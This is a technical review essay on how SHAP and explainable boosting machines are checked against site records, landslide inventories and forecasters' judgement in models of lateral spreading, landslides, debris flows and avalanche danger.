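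A different baseline could not explain this reversal, because some of the lowest scores were for the strongest shaking. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) checked the effect directly in similar models, trained on 7,291 sites from the same earthquake without elevation as an input. He used a solver, a program that either proves a rule for every possible input or returns a counterexample. It found a case in which raising the shaking from 0.42 to 0.52 g, with everything else fixed, lowered the log-odds by 0.15. Kumar also varied the shaking for 120 sample site profiles. In all 12 versions of the boosted-tree model trained without constraints, the prediction for every profile fell at some point as shaking increased. SHAP had described the direction of the effect correctly, so it was not the cause of the reversal.

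### Tracing the mismatches to their sources

Hsiao and colleagues examined individual failures as well as the general pattern. Site 56297 moved 0.388 metres, but the model gave it only a 15.86% chance of spreading. Distance to the river contributed most to this low estimate, with a score of −1.6, because the dataset put the site 2,104 metres away. That distance was measured to the Avon and left out the Shirley Stream, which runs through an area where the model identified only a quarter of the spreading sites in the test data.

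An engineer would have accepted this explanation, since a site two kilometres from any riverbank ought to be safe. The explanation was faithful and plausible, but the prediction failed because the input distance was wrong. Correcting the distance might not have fixed the prediction, because Hsiao and colleagues note that spreading was rare near other small streams. *Mapping surface liquefaction* also found that liquefaction was more common in abandoned stream channels, which distance to a present-day river cannot capture.

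The model erred in the opposite direction at site 32896, which is 465 metres from the river with groundwater at 1.8 metres. It gave the site a 76.60% chance of spreading, but the ground moved 0.259 metres, just under the threshold. Hsiao and colleagues call the label ambiguous and consider the explanation sound. That is reasonable, because the satellite method is accurate only down to about 0.2 to 0.3 metres, according to Rathje, Secara and colleagues (2017) in *Liquefaction-Induced Horizontal Displacements from the Canterbury Earthquake Sequence in New Zealand*. But the same doubt applies to labels just above the threshold, including the one for site 56297, which nobody calls ambiguous even though the site exceeded the threshold by only 9 centimetres.

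#### Two records of the same ground

A cluster of sites with shaking between 0.43 and 0.47 g and elevations above 3 metres had high scores for shaking. According to the satellite record, 77% of the training sites in this group spread laterally, compared with 44% of lower sites with the same shaking. But inspectors who walked the area recorded "minor liquefaction with no apparent lateral movement".

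Inspectors infer movement from cracks, while the satellite method calculates the average movement of a patch of ground. *Liquefaction-induced lateral displacements from the Canterbury earthquake sequence in New Zealand*, a thesis on the satellite method, compared the two methods along four lines running away from the Avon. The satellite figures were somewhat larger, partly because ground can stretch without cracking. If that happened in the cluster, the inspectors missed real movement.

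Other evidence supports the opposite view. Bowen and colleagues examined displacements calculated from airborne laser surveys, a related technique. Properties where inspectors had found moderate, minor or no liquefaction still showed 100 to 300 millimetres of movement. Bowen and colleagues thought much of this was noise, but that some could be real movement unrelated to lateral spreading. Hsiao and colleagues used 300 millimetres, the upper end of that range, as their threshold.

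Hsiao and colleagues attribute the high shaking scores to the difference in method. That explanation holds only if the satellite labels are wrong here or the ground moved without spreading. If the ground did spread, the labels are right and the inspectors' map is wrong. Relabelling the cluster from the inspectors' map and retraining the model would at least show how much of the odd pattern depends on which record is used. Until then, the mismatch comes from a conflict between the two records, which the model's output cannot resolve because the model was trained on one of them.

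#### Strong shaking on safe ground

The negative scores at the strongest shaking are easier to explain. Of the training sites with shaking above 0.52 g, 83% had no spreading (119 sites), compared with 58% of all training sites. Between 0.47 and 0.50 g, 84% of sites above 4 metres in elevation had no spreading, compared with 42% of lower sites. Hsiao and colleagues point out that this higher ground is also further from the river.

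Bowen and colleagues describe a similar pattern on the ground along one stretch of the Avon, where the largest movements mostly stayed within the lower river terraces. The upper terraces liquefied widely without significant spreading, probably because their denser soil lost less strength. The model had no information about soil density, and in its data strong shaking happened to coincide with ground that resisted spreading, so it learned to predict less spreading where shaking was strong.

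The raw rates explain less at the other end of the scale. Of the training sites between 0.37 and 0.375 g, 46% spread laterally, only slightly more than the 42% across the whole training set. The score of +1.29 for shaking at site 3781 must therefore come partly from how shaking combines with the other inputs.

Relabelling also would not fix the dataset's narrow range of shaking, from about 0.33 to 0.57 g. At the denser Avondale site, shaking of 0.37 g caused spreading but 0.19 g did not. Most sites in the dataset probably shook hard enough to spread if their soil and surroundings allowed it, so the differences between them depended mainly on the ground. The data lack the comparison that best supports the engineers' expectation, between weak and strong shaking at the same place. In 2020, Rathje and Durante left shaking out of an earlier model of 1,702 sites because it varied so little there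 that it could mislead.

### What soil tests changed

If soil was the missing factor, adding soil data should improve the predictions. Engineers test soil by pushing an instrumented cone into the ground and recording the resistance. From the readings they calculate a soil-type index, which is higher for clay, and a measure of strength. Hsiao and colleagues calculated the median and spread of both over the 4 metres below the water table and trained two more models with these values added.

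| Model | Inputs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | Five site measurements | 84.21% |
| B | The same five and four soil measures | 82.77% |
| C | Model B's inputs without slope and the two strength measures | 85.54% |

Model A got 14 more test sites right than Model B and 13 fewer than Model C. Another random split of the data could easily change that order.

The explanations improved more than the accuracy did. In Model B, clayey soil lowered the predicted chance of spreading, as it should. Very sandy soil also lowered it slightly, which fits strength readings showing that the sandiest sites in Christchurch had dense sand. This effect was correct, even though it contradicts the simple expectation that sand is dangerous. At site 17049, for example, Model A gave a 61% chance of spreading, while Model B correctly predicted none because the soil was strong sand.

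Site 5252, 99 metres from the river, shows the reverse. The ground there spread, as Model A predicted. Model B lowered its estimate of the risk because the soil was clayey, a reason any engineer would endorse, but its prediction was wrong. Model C got both sites right, but Hsiao and colleagues warn that it may not work elsewhere because it infers soil strength from soil type, and the two are closely related in the Christchurch data.

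Shaking was still the most important input in Model B, and stronger shaking still lowered the predicted chance of ground failure. Either soil was not the main reason for this reversal, or the four numbers used to summarise the soil were too crude. For example, a median ignores the order of the layers, although a metre of clay protects a site more near the surface than deep down.

Hsiao, Rathje and Kumar (2025) tested a fuller summary of the soil data in *Investigating the Effect of CPT in Lateral Spreading Prediction Using Explainable AI*. For each of the two soil measures, a neural network compressed 200 readings from the top 10 metres into ten numbers that preserved the general shape of the profile. On the 3,364 sites with both kinds of data, accuracy rose from 0.79 without soil data to 0.83. The older medians and spreads reached 0.82, so most of the gain came from adding soil data, not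 from the fuller summary. The most influential of the new numbers tracked the soil between 1 and 3 metres down, where sandier soil raised the predicted risk. This number mattered less where groundwater was deep, which makes physical sense because dry soil does not liquefy. Elevation, shaking, groundwater and river distance all influenced the predictions more than any soil number.

### Editing a model by hand

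SHAP can expose a reversed relation in a boosted-tree model but gives an engineer no way to correct it. The next study used a model that engineers can both read and change. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, trained an explainable boosting machine, which calculates its log-odds score $s$ as a sum of separate terms:

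$$s = c + \sum_{j} g_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} m_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here $c$ is a constant, each $g_j$ is a curve for one input, and each $m_{jk}$ is a two-dimensional map for a pair of inputs. Training starts by building a tiny decision tree that uses only one input to reduce the current errors, and adding 1% of the tree's output to the model. It then does the same for the next input, cycling through the inputs for up to 5,000 rounds. Since each tree uses only one input, the trees for a given input add up to a single curve. Training then fits the maps for pairs in the same way.

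The Christchurch model has five inputs, and an engineer can plot its whole calculation as five curves, one for each input, and ten maps, one for each pair of inputs. Nobody has to estimate an attribution, so a mismatch with the site records can't come from an error in the explanation method. The engineer has to read the curves and maps together, because shaking appears in one curve and four maps.

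The model scored 0.80 on test data, compared with 0.84 for a boosted-tree model trained on the same 7,291 sites. Its curve for shaking peaked near 0.46 g and turned strongly negative above 0.51 g. Its curve for groundwater lowered the predicted risk where water was shallower than 0.7 metres, a fault that nobody had reported in the 2024 model. The training data contained only 21 such sites, 2 of which had spread. A similar fault appeared where groundwater was shallower than 1.2 metres and shaking exceeded 0.51 g, a combination found at 35 training sites, 2 of which had spread.

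If each of the 21 sites had independently had the overall 42% chance of spreading, a spreading rate this low would occur about once in 700 times, so something probably protected those sites. But neighbouring sites share their soil, so the 21 may amount to only a few independent observations, too few to separate the effect of shallow water from whatever else the sites had in common.

Hsiao and colleagues edited the terms for shaking, groundwater and river distance. They left slope alone because it had little influence, and elevation because it has no clear physical meaning. They took 100 evenly spaced points from each curve, kept those that agreed with engineering knowledge, and fitted them with a smooth S-shaped curve that only rises or only falls. They discarded the groundwater points below 0.7 metres and those between 1.0 and 1.5 metres. The S-shape fitted river distance badly, so they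 drew a step by hand, reasoning that a site either has an open bank nearby or does not.

They had to edit the maps differently. For the map of groundwater and shaking, they added the two new curves together and stretched the sum to the range of the original map. They then replaced only the cells where the original differed from the stretched sum by more than 40% of that range, about 12% of the map. They edited the maps for distance with groundwater and distance with shaking in the same way.

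After the edit, the SHAP scores for shaking rose with shaking, which Hsiao and colleagues rightly present as an improvement in physical consistency. But this is not evidence that the edited model is right about how the ground behaves. They had discarded the points that deviated from the expected trend and fitted a curve that had to follow it, so the agreement was largely built in.

Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.76 on the validation data and from 0.80 to 0.75 on the test data. The edit changed the predictions for 165 of about 1,094 test sites:

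| What happened at the site | Wrong before, right after | Right before, wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| It spread | 35 | 31 |
| It did not spread | 21 | 78 |

The edited model therefore raised 57 more false alarms but detected only 4 more spreading sites. That is almost no extra detection, even for an engineer who might accept more false alarms for the sake of caution.

#### Site 2639

Site 2639, 90 metres from the river, shook at 0.52 g but did not spread. The original model predicted this correctly, mainly because its map for distance and shaking contributed −3.7 to the log-odds of spreading. On that map, strong shaking beside a river made spreading much less likely, which makes no physical sense. After the edit, the same term contributed +3.2 and the model wrongly predicted spreading. That change alone multiplied the predicted odds of spreading by about 1,000.

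Hsiao and colleagues prefer the edited model's explanation even though its prediction is wrong. They suggest that something outside the five inputs, such as soil type, protected the site. The original model could use only those inputs, so it predicted the outcome correctly but wrongly attributed it to strong shaking.

### Whether expert expectation should override the data

A rule that strong shaking protects riverside land can score well in Christchurch only because of where the shaking happened to be strongest in February 2011. In another city, or in another Christchurch earthquake, the rule could mark dangerous land as safe, which is the best argument for editing the model. The test cannot detect this risk because its data contain the same coincidence as the training data, so a loss of 4 to 5 points is weak evidence against the edit. The test also cannot show that the edited model would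 do better elsewhere, and Hsiao and colleagues did not try it on another earthquake.

Hsiao and colleagues' argument about soil is plausible but unproven. The Avondale sites and the river terraces show that soil density can decide whether ground spreads. But they cite no soil test from site 2639, and Model B in the 2024 study had soil data and still reversed the effect of shaking. Adding the fuller soil profiles to the explainable boosting machine would test the argument directly. If missing soil information caused the faults, the dips in the curves should shrink without any editing.

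The edit also removes a warning. The −3.7 at site 2639 was physically wrong, but it was a sign that something unexplained had kept strongly shaken riverside ground in place. After the edit, an engineer sees a prediction of spreading at a strongly shaken site close to the river. The input is still missing, but nothing in the explanation gives the engineer a reason to doubt the prediction or order a soil test.

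Nor does hand-editing guarantee that the faults are gone, as Kumar points out. In the original model the most influential term was the map for elevation and shaking, and the edit left that map as it was. This may be one reason why editing cost so little. When Kumar instead forced the prediction never to fall as shaking increased, accuracy dropped from 80.1% to 70.5% in an explainable boosting machine. In a boosted-tree model, similar limits on shaking, groundwater and distance lowered it from 82.5% to 69.3%. Always predicting "no spreading" would score about 58%, so a large share of what these models had learned depended on the reversed pattern. (Kumar puts the cost of the hand-edit itself at about 10 points, roughly twice what the 2026 study reports.)

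Reading explanations one site at a time may also miss the remaining faults. Kumar describes a site with groundwater 5.65 metres down, where engineers would expect no spreading at the surface. His boosted-tree model gave spreading there a 91% chance. SHAP ranked groundwater last of the four inputs, at −0.12, while distance, shaking and slope all raised the predicted risk. Kumar argues that an engineer would find this explanation reasonable. A careful one might not, because distance contributed +1.67 even though the site was 1.21 kilometres from the nearest bank, about twice as far as spreading reached in the areas studied along the Avon (roughly 600 metres). But the engineer would have to question the distance score to discover a problem with how the model used groundwater.

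The Canterbury earthquakes offer a better test than either accuracy on the February data or agreement with experts. Bowen and colleagues list four major earthquakes between September 2010 and December 2011, all of which caused some spreading. Typical shaking in the eastern suburbs ranged from 0.16 to 0.23 g in the first and from 0.22 to 0.67 g in February. Training a model on several of these earthquakes would provide examples of the same site under weak and strong shaking with nearly the same soil, which the February data lack. In the meantime, engineers could keep both versions of the model and investigate where they disagree, starting with the soil at the 165 test sites where the edit changed the prediction.

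## Landslides and debris flows: explanations checked against inventories and physical expectations

The Christchurch researchers had measurements of how far each site moved. Landslide researchers usually have only a list of recorded landslide locations. They use it to make a susceptibility map, which scores every place in a region by how likely a landslide is there but doesn't predict when one will happen.

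In *Landslide susceptibility mapping with explainable AI techniques*, Buchauer, Sapena and colleagues mapped landslide susceptibility in the German state of Bavaria. They divided the state into slope units, pieces of terrain that follow ridges and drainage lines, and checked which units contained any of the 11,193 landslides in their inventory. More than 80 inputs, which geologists call conditioning factors, described the terrain, rock, soil and land cover of each unit. A neural network learned to separate the units with recorded landslides from the rest. Its AUC was 0.953, which means that if one unit with a recorded landslide and one without are picked at random, the network gives the first a higher score about 95% of the time. According to SHAP, geology, soil and varied terrain strongly influenced the scores.

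Landslide inventories record slopes that failed, but nobody keeps an equivalent list of stable slopes. A unit without a recorded landslide may be stable, or it may have failed without being recorded. Researchers therefore have to decide which places to treat as free of landslides, and their decision affects both the model and the explanation.

### How researchers usually judge SHAP results

In *The Transparency Revolution in Geohazard Science*, Tosan, Nourani and colleagues (2026) screened 448 articles on explainable AI for natural hazards, published between 2021 and September 2025, and kept 87. Most of the 87 were about landslides or floods, and SHAP was so common that the team calls it the de facto standard. They generally left out papers that reported only a standard importance plot, so everyday practice is probably less thorough than the work they reviewed.

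Researchers usually check an explanation by ranking the model's inputs and seeing whether the ranking fits what specialists already know. Tosan and colleagues describe agreement with known physical principles as "powerful validation". They are also impressed by a study of bridges at risk from erosion, in which the model's top risk factor matched that of 26 field engineers. That match is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the factor moves the predictions in the right direction or whether the model's other factors make sense.

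The same review describes a study in which Lv and colleagues trained two accurate models on the same landslide inventory, and SHAP gave opposite results for relief, the difference in height across an area. Higher relief lowered the predicted risk in a boosted-tree model and raised it in a neural network. An expert could defend either result, because high relief often means steep slopes but can also mean rock strong enough to stand high. Experts therefore need to write down the direction they expect before they see the plot, because otherwise almost any direction can count as agreement.

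Arellano, Hölbling and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting landslide susceptibility models using explainable machine learning*, compare SHAP results with established knowledge of landforms where inventories are incomplete. They also examine how sensitive the results are to the inventory and the sampling. Hindsight affects this second check less, because a SHAP ranking that changes with the sample is unreliable whichever version the expert prefers.

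### Hong Kong: agreement with landslide statistics

In *Validating and enhancing data-driven landslide susceptibility prediction* (*International Journal of Digital Earth*, 2025), Yu, Chen and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model for Hong Kong and used SHAP to rank its inputs. Slope had an average SHAP value of 1.31, the stream power index (an estimate of how strongly running water can erode the ground) 1.12, and land use 0.67. This order matched the one they derived from earlier landslide statistics, and they concluded that the match verified that the model's predictions were reliable.

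The Hong Kong study calls these orderings "feature permutation", a term that usually refers to shuffling one input's values and measuring how much the model's accuracy falls. *Dynamic landslide susceptibility mapping over recent three decades* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper that shares two authors with the Hong Kong study, uses the term for a ranking by average SHAP size. It avoids shuffling because removing one of two correlated inputs may barely affect accuracy. The Hong Kong comparison therefore appears to involve one explanation method and one set of statistics, with no separate shuffling test.

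Correlated inputs are also a problem for SHAP. The two highest-ranked inputs in Hong Kong, slope and the stream power index, overlap because the formula for the index includes slope. Small choices in preparing the data can also change a ranking. Tosan and colleagues describe a study in which switching from slope units to another way of dividing the land made elevation and slope swap places at the top of the ranking.

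The second part of the Hong Kong study used satellite radar, which can detect ground movement of a few millimetres a year by comparing images from different dates. Yu and colleagues used the measured movement to adjust their susceptibility map, and the area rated high or very high grew by 13%. This adjustment changed the prediction but did not test the SHAP results. They also compared the susceptibility map with the measured movement, which tests the prediction if they used the map from before the adjustment.

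Rating a larger area as dangerous does not necessarily make a map better. Ma and colleagues adjusted their map of Hong Kong's Lantau Island with a rule that could raise a place's rating but never lower it. If radar showed movement faster than 10 millimetres a year, even a place rated very low became very high. The share of the island rated very high in 2008 rose from 8.2% to 13.5%, but under this rule it could not have fallen. Yu and colleagues used a different procedure, but their 13% also needs to be checked against later landslides before it can count as an improvement.

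Other studies also check the prediction and then present the explanation beside it. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Estimating Surface Deformation in Landslide Areas*, estimated ground movement where radar coverage had gaps. Their estimates agreed with satellite positioning at two benchmarks to within 0.6 millimetres, and the predicted pattern fitted damage seen in the field. SHAP linked damaged protective works to greater movement, but the damage may be a result of the movement, since moving ground can break a retaining wall. Both checks concern the amount of movement, so even more accurate measurements at the benchmarks would not show which came first.

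### When one inventory supplies both sides

Statistics from the inventory used to train a model are not independent evidence about what causes landslides. A model that fits well reproduces the inventory's main patterns, so those patterns should also appear in its SHAP values. Comparing the SHAP values with the inventory statistics can expose a mistake in the training or in the SHAP calculation, but not an error in the inventory, which would affect both.

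Suppose a region has 5,000 slopes near roads and 5,000 far from them, and 10% of each group fail. People report 90% of the failures near roads but only 30% of the others. The inventory then lists 450 landslides near roads and 150 elsewhere, so slopes near roads seem three times as likely to fail. A model trained on the inventory learns this pattern, SHAP gives road distance a high score, and the inventory's statistics show the same pattern. An engineer would probably accept the result, since cutting a road into a hillside can destabilise it.

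An update exposed a gap of this type in the Bavarian inventory. Inspectors had concentrated on the Alps and the Franconian Jura, where they expected landslides. In mid-2024 the state environment agency added 802 records, mostly of older landslides in districts with few earlier entries. Buchauer and colleagues found that their model had wrongly given many of these places low scores. The AUC of 0.953 had not revealed the problem because the test data came from the same incomplete inventory.

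The gap also casts doubt on the explanation. Some rocks and soils are common in the Alps and rare elsewhere in Bavaria, so a high SHAP score for geology may partly reflect where inspectors went. Retraining the model with the 802 records and recalculating the scores would show how much of geology's influence remains.

Biased records sometimes produce an explanation that looks wrong, which gives researchers a reason to investigate. For example, Tosan and colleagues cite a flood study in which social and economic biases in insurance data led to a result that made no physical sense. The road example is more dangerous because researchers are less likely to question a biased result that looks right.

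#### Choosing the places without landslides

Ma and colleagues used records of more than 4,000 landslides on Lantau from 1992 to 2019 and selected an equal number of points without landslides. They picked half of these points at random. For the other half, they favoured flat and urban areas and types of rock and land use where landslides had been rare. They also coded each type of rock and land use from 1 to 3 according to how often landslides had occurred on it.

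SHAP then ranked slope first and showed that higher codes for rock and land use raised the predicted risk. The researchers had already built all three relations into the data. Greater distance from roads also raised the predicted risk, possibly because many landslide-free points came from urban areas, where roads are close.

SHAP ranked the number of extreme rainfall days in the year second, and Ma and colleagues linked this to the larger number of landslides in years with more such days. However, the yearly counts don't confirm the SHAP result, because the model could not learn from the data that wet years bring more landslides. Each year contributed as many landslide-free points as landslides, so a wet year added equally to both groups. The model could learn only that, within a year, landslides were more common in the parts of the island with more extreme rainfall days.

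The radar measurements come closer to testing whether rain moves slopes than any count from the training inventory, because they don't depend on which landslides people recorded. At several points the ground moved faster during heavy rain, including in June 2008, when about 1,250 millimetres fell. However, Ma and colleagues chose some of these points from areas already known to be moving, so they may not represent the island's slopes in general.

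Some researchers use SHAP to choose the landslide-free points. In a study that Tosan and colleagues praise, Li and Tian trained a first model and used SHAP to derive a rule that densely vegetated ground is stable. They then replaced the randomly chosen landslide-free points with points that satisfied the rule, and the AUC rose from 0.914 to 0.986. If the test points followed the same rule, part of that rise came from an easier test. A second SHAP analysis would also probably give vegetation more importance, whatever its real effect on slopes.

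### Debris flows after wildfire

A debris flow is a fast-moving mixture of water, mud and rock that runs down a channel. Heavy rain on recently burned hillsides often sets one off. Ledingham, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Post-Wildfire Debris-Flow Prediction*, used 1,550 records from the US Geological Survey, each describing one burned basin in one storm. The records covered 34 fires in seven western states, and 334 included a debris flow.

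Ledingham and colleagues compared 15 models and applied SHAP to four of the best. Three of these, random forest, XGBoost and CatBoost, combine many decision trees. The fourth, TabPFN, is a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. They measured accuracy with the threat score, which is the number of correctly predicted debris flows divided by the number of cases in which one was predicted or occurred. TabPFN scored 0.637 and the three tree models scored between 0.620 and 0.622.

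The table gives each input's SHAP rank (1 is the most important) and the direction Ledingham and colleagues expected from earlier research.

| Input | Random forest | XGBoost | CatBoost | TabPFN | Expected effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total rain in the storm | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Raises risk |
| Peak 15-minute rain intensity | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Raises risk |
| Peak 30-minute rain intensity | 1 | 6 | 8 | 3 | Raises risk |
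| Share of basin steep and badly burned | 5 | 5 | 3 | 8 | Raises risk |
| Peak 60-minute rain intensity | 3 | 10 | 5 | 5 | Raises risk |
| Soil erodibility | 10 | 3 | 4 | 7 | Raises risk |
| Average rain intensity | 7 | 4 | 9 | 6 | Raises risk |
| Storm duration | 6 | 9 | 10 | 4 | No clear expectation |
| Average burn severity | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 | Raises risk |
| Basin area | 9 | 7 | 6 | 10 | No clear expectation |

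#### Do the models rely on the same inputs?

Of the four models, only TabPFN has total rain and peak intensity over 15 and 30 minutes as its top three inputs, although Ledingham and colleagues conclude that all four converged on these. Total rain is the only input in every model's top three, and CatBoost ranks 30-minute intensity eighth.

The rankings from random forest and XGBoost differ most. Their correlation is only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, although the two models' threat scores are almost identical (0.620 and 0.621). The correlation between the random forest and TabPFN rankings is 0.75. Ledingham and colleagues warn that no single model's ranking is a definitive statement of physical importance.

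Random forest ranks all three peak intensities in its top four inputs, while XGBoost ranks one first and another last. Some of the disagreement is harmless, because the three have correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 and a model can use one in place of another with little effect on its predictions. SHAP values are additive, so researchers could sum the three scores for each case and rank peak rainfall as a single input. That would be a fairer test of whether the models give rainfall similar importance.

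Soil erodibility ranks third in XGBoost and last in random forest, and correlated rainfall inputs do not explain the difference. Ledingham and colleagues suggest that boosted trees use soil to correct errors that remain after using rainfall, but they did not test this. The data need checking first, because one debris-flow record has an erodibility of 11.36, while the median is 0.24 and no record without a debris flow exceeds 0.98. This value looks like an entry error, and a tree model could learn from it.

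#### Are the scores stable?

To check whether the SHAP results were stable, Ledingham and colleagues divided the records into five groups, trained TabPFN on four of them and calculated SHAP values for a sample from the fifth. They repeated this with each group held out in turn, for ten different divisions, which gave 50 sets of scores. Total rain and the 15- and 30-minute intensities had high scores in nearly every set. Average burn severity and basin area had lower scores that varied more, so their exact ranks are unreliable.

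This check shows how much the scores depend on which records are in the training data, but it is a fairly mild test. Any two training sets share about three-quarters or more of their records, and basins from one fire can appear in both the training and test groups. A recording bias throughout the dataset would be present in all 50 sets and make the scores look stable. Leaving out whole fires, or the 61% of records from southern California, would be a harder test.

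#### Do the effects have the expected sign?

For each input and model, Ledingham and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the input's values and its SHAP scores. They treated correlations between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible. A correlation above 0.15 meant that higher values of the input generally raised the predicted risk. Eight inputs had a clear expected sign, which was positive for each, and all four models matched it in all 32 cases.

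Taking the expected signs from earlier research is a strength because it leaves less room for explaining a result after seeing it. Models can also fail such checks. Tosan and colleagues describe a study in which SHAP showed that a less accurate model had learned physically implausible relations.

But this test was easy to pass, because all eight inputs already had a positive rank correlation with debris flows in the raw data, from 0.03 for soil erodibility to 0.42 for peak rain intensity. A model that had learned only these simple trends would also have passed. Some of the expectations came from the same Geological Survey research that had compiled the dataset, so they were not fully independent of it. The expectation about intense rain also has separate physical support, since burned ground sheds water quickly.

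A single correlation can also hide a reversal at the highest intensities, where it matters most. For example, ten storms ordered from least to most intense could have SHAP scores for intensity that rank 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10, 7, 5 and 3, where 1 is the lowest score. The scores rise through the first seven storms and then fall, so the most intense storm has the third-lowest score. The rank correlation is 0.41, far above the 0.15 threshold, so a model that treated the most violent storms as fairly safe would pass the test. The Christchurch model, which lacked soil data, treated the strongest shaking in much the same way. A plot of the scores against intensity would reveal the problem.

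### From a region to a single slope

Averaging SHAP values over a region can hide large local differences, so some researchers map them. *On the use of explainable AI for susceptibility modeling* examines the spatial pattern of these values. In a European wildfire study that Tosan and colleagues describe, such maps showed that solar radiation drove the predicted risk in the south and lack of rain drove it in the north.

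Ledingham and colleagues mapped SHAP values for two California fires, each time using a TabPFN model trained without data from that fire. For the Grand Prix–Old fire, the SHAP values for rain intensity, burn severity, steep burned ground and soil erodibility all closely followed the values of those inputs, with rank correlations from 0.67 to 0.92. Across the Station fire's basins, the correlations for burn severity and soil were still above 0.7, but those for 15-minute rain intensity and steep burned ground were between 0.27 and 0.45, even though rain intensity was TabPFN's most important input overall.

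The matching maps cannot show that the model was not relying on spurious associations, although Ledingham and colleagues take them as a sign of this. SHAP calculates each score from the model's response to an input, so a map of the scores will often resemble a map of the input, even if the input has nothing to do with debris flows. To test whether the input is related to debris flows, researchers would have to compare the maps with evidence from the basins, such as where the flows began and whether the burned soil there had repelled water.

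Tosan and colleagues describe work by Teke and Kavzoglu in which slope and elevation were the most important inputs across a region, but a different input ranked first for each of three landslides. The review calls the top-ranked input the primary cause of each landslide. But these inputs were only the ones that influenced the model's predictions most, and the slopes might have failed for other reasons.

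Finding the cause of a landslide usually requires a site investigation, in which engineers examine the soil, the water and the surface along which the ground slid. Few studies have compared a local explanation with the findings of such an investigation. Tosan and colleagues report that the SHAP explanation for one landslide agreed with an independent site investigation. Because the investigation could have contradicted the explanation, their agreement is better evidence than a match with the training inventory. But one case does not show how often such explanations are right, and researchers may be less likely to publish a mismatch. Measuring that rate would require a set of investigated landslides chosen before anyone had seen the model's explanations.

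## Swiss avalanche forecasts: explanations compared with forecasters' knowledge

Swiss avalanche forecasters publish an expert judgement every day in winter, whereas engineers investigate few landslides closely. The forecasters' bulletin comes out at 17:00, covers the next 24 hours and gives each region a danger level from 1 (low) to 5 (very high). The level depends on how unstable the snow is, how common unstable spots are and how large an avalanche could be. The bulletin also names the main problem. In a new-snow problem, recent snowfall could slide. In a persistent-weak-layer problem, a fragile layer within the older snow could give way, even well after a storm.

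### The model and its first live winter

In *Data-driven automated predictions of the avalanche danger level for dry-snow conditions*, Pérez-Guillén, Techel and colleagues (2022) trained a random forest of 1,000 decision trees to predict the danger level at weather stations across the Swiss Alps. The model's 30 inputs include new snow, wind, temperature and radiation, as well as snow-cover properties that a physical simulation called SNOWPACK calculates from weather data. The model gives a probability for each level from 1 to 4, because level 5 was so rare that the researchers merged it with level 4. The expected danger value is the average of the levels weighted by their probabilities, so a 40% chance of level 3 and a 60% chance of level 4 gives 3.6.

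The model first ran live in the winter of 2020 to 2021. *Assessing the performance and explainability of an avalanche danger forecast model* (Pérez-Guillén, Techel and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's forecasts with the bulletins on 138 days. The model had almost no influence on the bulletins, because only one forecaster saw its output that winter, and he used it to monitor the model, not to prepare the bulletin. According to Pérez-Guillén's published reply to the reviewers, that forecaster was Frank Techel, a co-author of both studies.

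For the slopes and elevations that the bulletin singled out as dangerous, the model predicted the published danger level 70.4% of the time. Predicting level 3 every day would have matched about 39% of bulletins. In the two winters used to test the model in 2022, trained observers in the field had agreed with the bulletin 75% of the time, so the model came fairly close to the level of agreement between observers and forecasters. When the model's prediction differed from the bulletin, it was usually one level lower.

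### What SHAP showed

Pérez-Guillén and colleagues calculated a separate set of SHAP scores for each danger level. The scores are in units of probability, so a score of +0.1 for level 4 adds ten percentage points to the predicted probability of that level.

The three-day and seven-day totals of new snow were among the five most important inputs for every danger level, as was skier penetration depth (how far a skier sinks into the snow). Large values pushed the prediction towards levels 3 and 4, and small values towards levels 1 and 2. Snow carried by wind had a similar but weaker effect. Forecasters would expect all of this in a storm. However, penetration depth is closely related to new snow, so its high rank partly repeats the finding about new snow.

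Measures of snowpack stability had less influence. The most influential was the critical cut length, which is how long a cut in a weak layer must be before a crack starts to spread by itself. Short lengths indicate unstable snow, and they raised the probability of levels 3 and 4, as they should. Other stability measures had little effect at any level.

One of them, the natural stability index, also showed an odd pattern. Low values, which indicate that snow could release without a skier, favoured levels 2 and 4, while high values favoured levels 1 and 3. Simon Horton, who reviewed the study for the journal, asked why such unstable snow would point to level 2, at which natural avalanches are unlikely. Pérez-Guillén agreed that the pattern was hard to interpret and cited earlier research in which the index separated stable from unstable snow poorly.

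The pattern is less damning than it looks. The four probabilities always add up to 1, so an input's four scores must add up to zero, and anything that raises one level has to lower another. This leaves no clear expected sign for the middle levels. Heavier snowfall should raise the probability of level 3 on a quiet day but lower it on a day already close to level 4. A single score for the expected danger value avoids the problem:

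$$\phi_i^{\text{danger}} = \phi_i^{(1)} + 2\phi_i^{(2)} + 3\phi_i^{(3)} + 4\phi_i^{(4)}$$

In an invented example, a low stability index has scores of −0.03, +0.02, −0.02 and +0.03 for levels 1 to 4. The signs alternate, as they did in the real scores. Multiplying each score by its level and adding the results gives a combined score of −0.03 + 0.04 − 0.06 + 0.12 = +0.07, so the unstable snow raised the predicted danger overall. Forecasters could check the sign of this combined score against what they know.

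### An explanation that predicts failures

If the model relies mainly on new snow and gives stability little weight, it should predict well when new snow is the problem and poorly when the danger comes from an old weak layer. Checking this requires the model's predictions and the bulletins, but not SHAP scores.

The model's agreement with the bulletin tended to be lower at weather stations where the bulletin reported a persistent weak layer more often (rank correlation −0.52), and higher where new-snow problems were common (0.42). The station at Weissfluhjoch, above Davos, had a persistent-weak-layer problem on 69% of days, compared with 36% at Vallée de la Sionne in the west. The correlation between the model's expected danger value and the bulletin was 0.78 at Weissfluhjoch and 0.90 at Vallée de la Sionne.

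The errors were also in the direction expected from the explanation. A model that relies on recent snowfall should lower its prediction too soon once the snow stops. At Weissfluhjoch in February 2021, the expected danger value dropped from 3 to 1.5, while the danger level in the bulletin fell gradually from the upper part of level 3.

The model's lower agreement with the bulletin where weak layers were common is better evidence that the SHAP explanation is faithful to the model than a forecaster's approval of its ranking. Almost any explanation of an avalanche model that put new snow first would look sensible, even if the explanation method were faulty. The claim that stability counts for little in the model has consequences that could have turned out to be false. If the model had in fact relied on weak layers, there would have been no particular reason for its agreement with the bulletin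 to fall where they were common.

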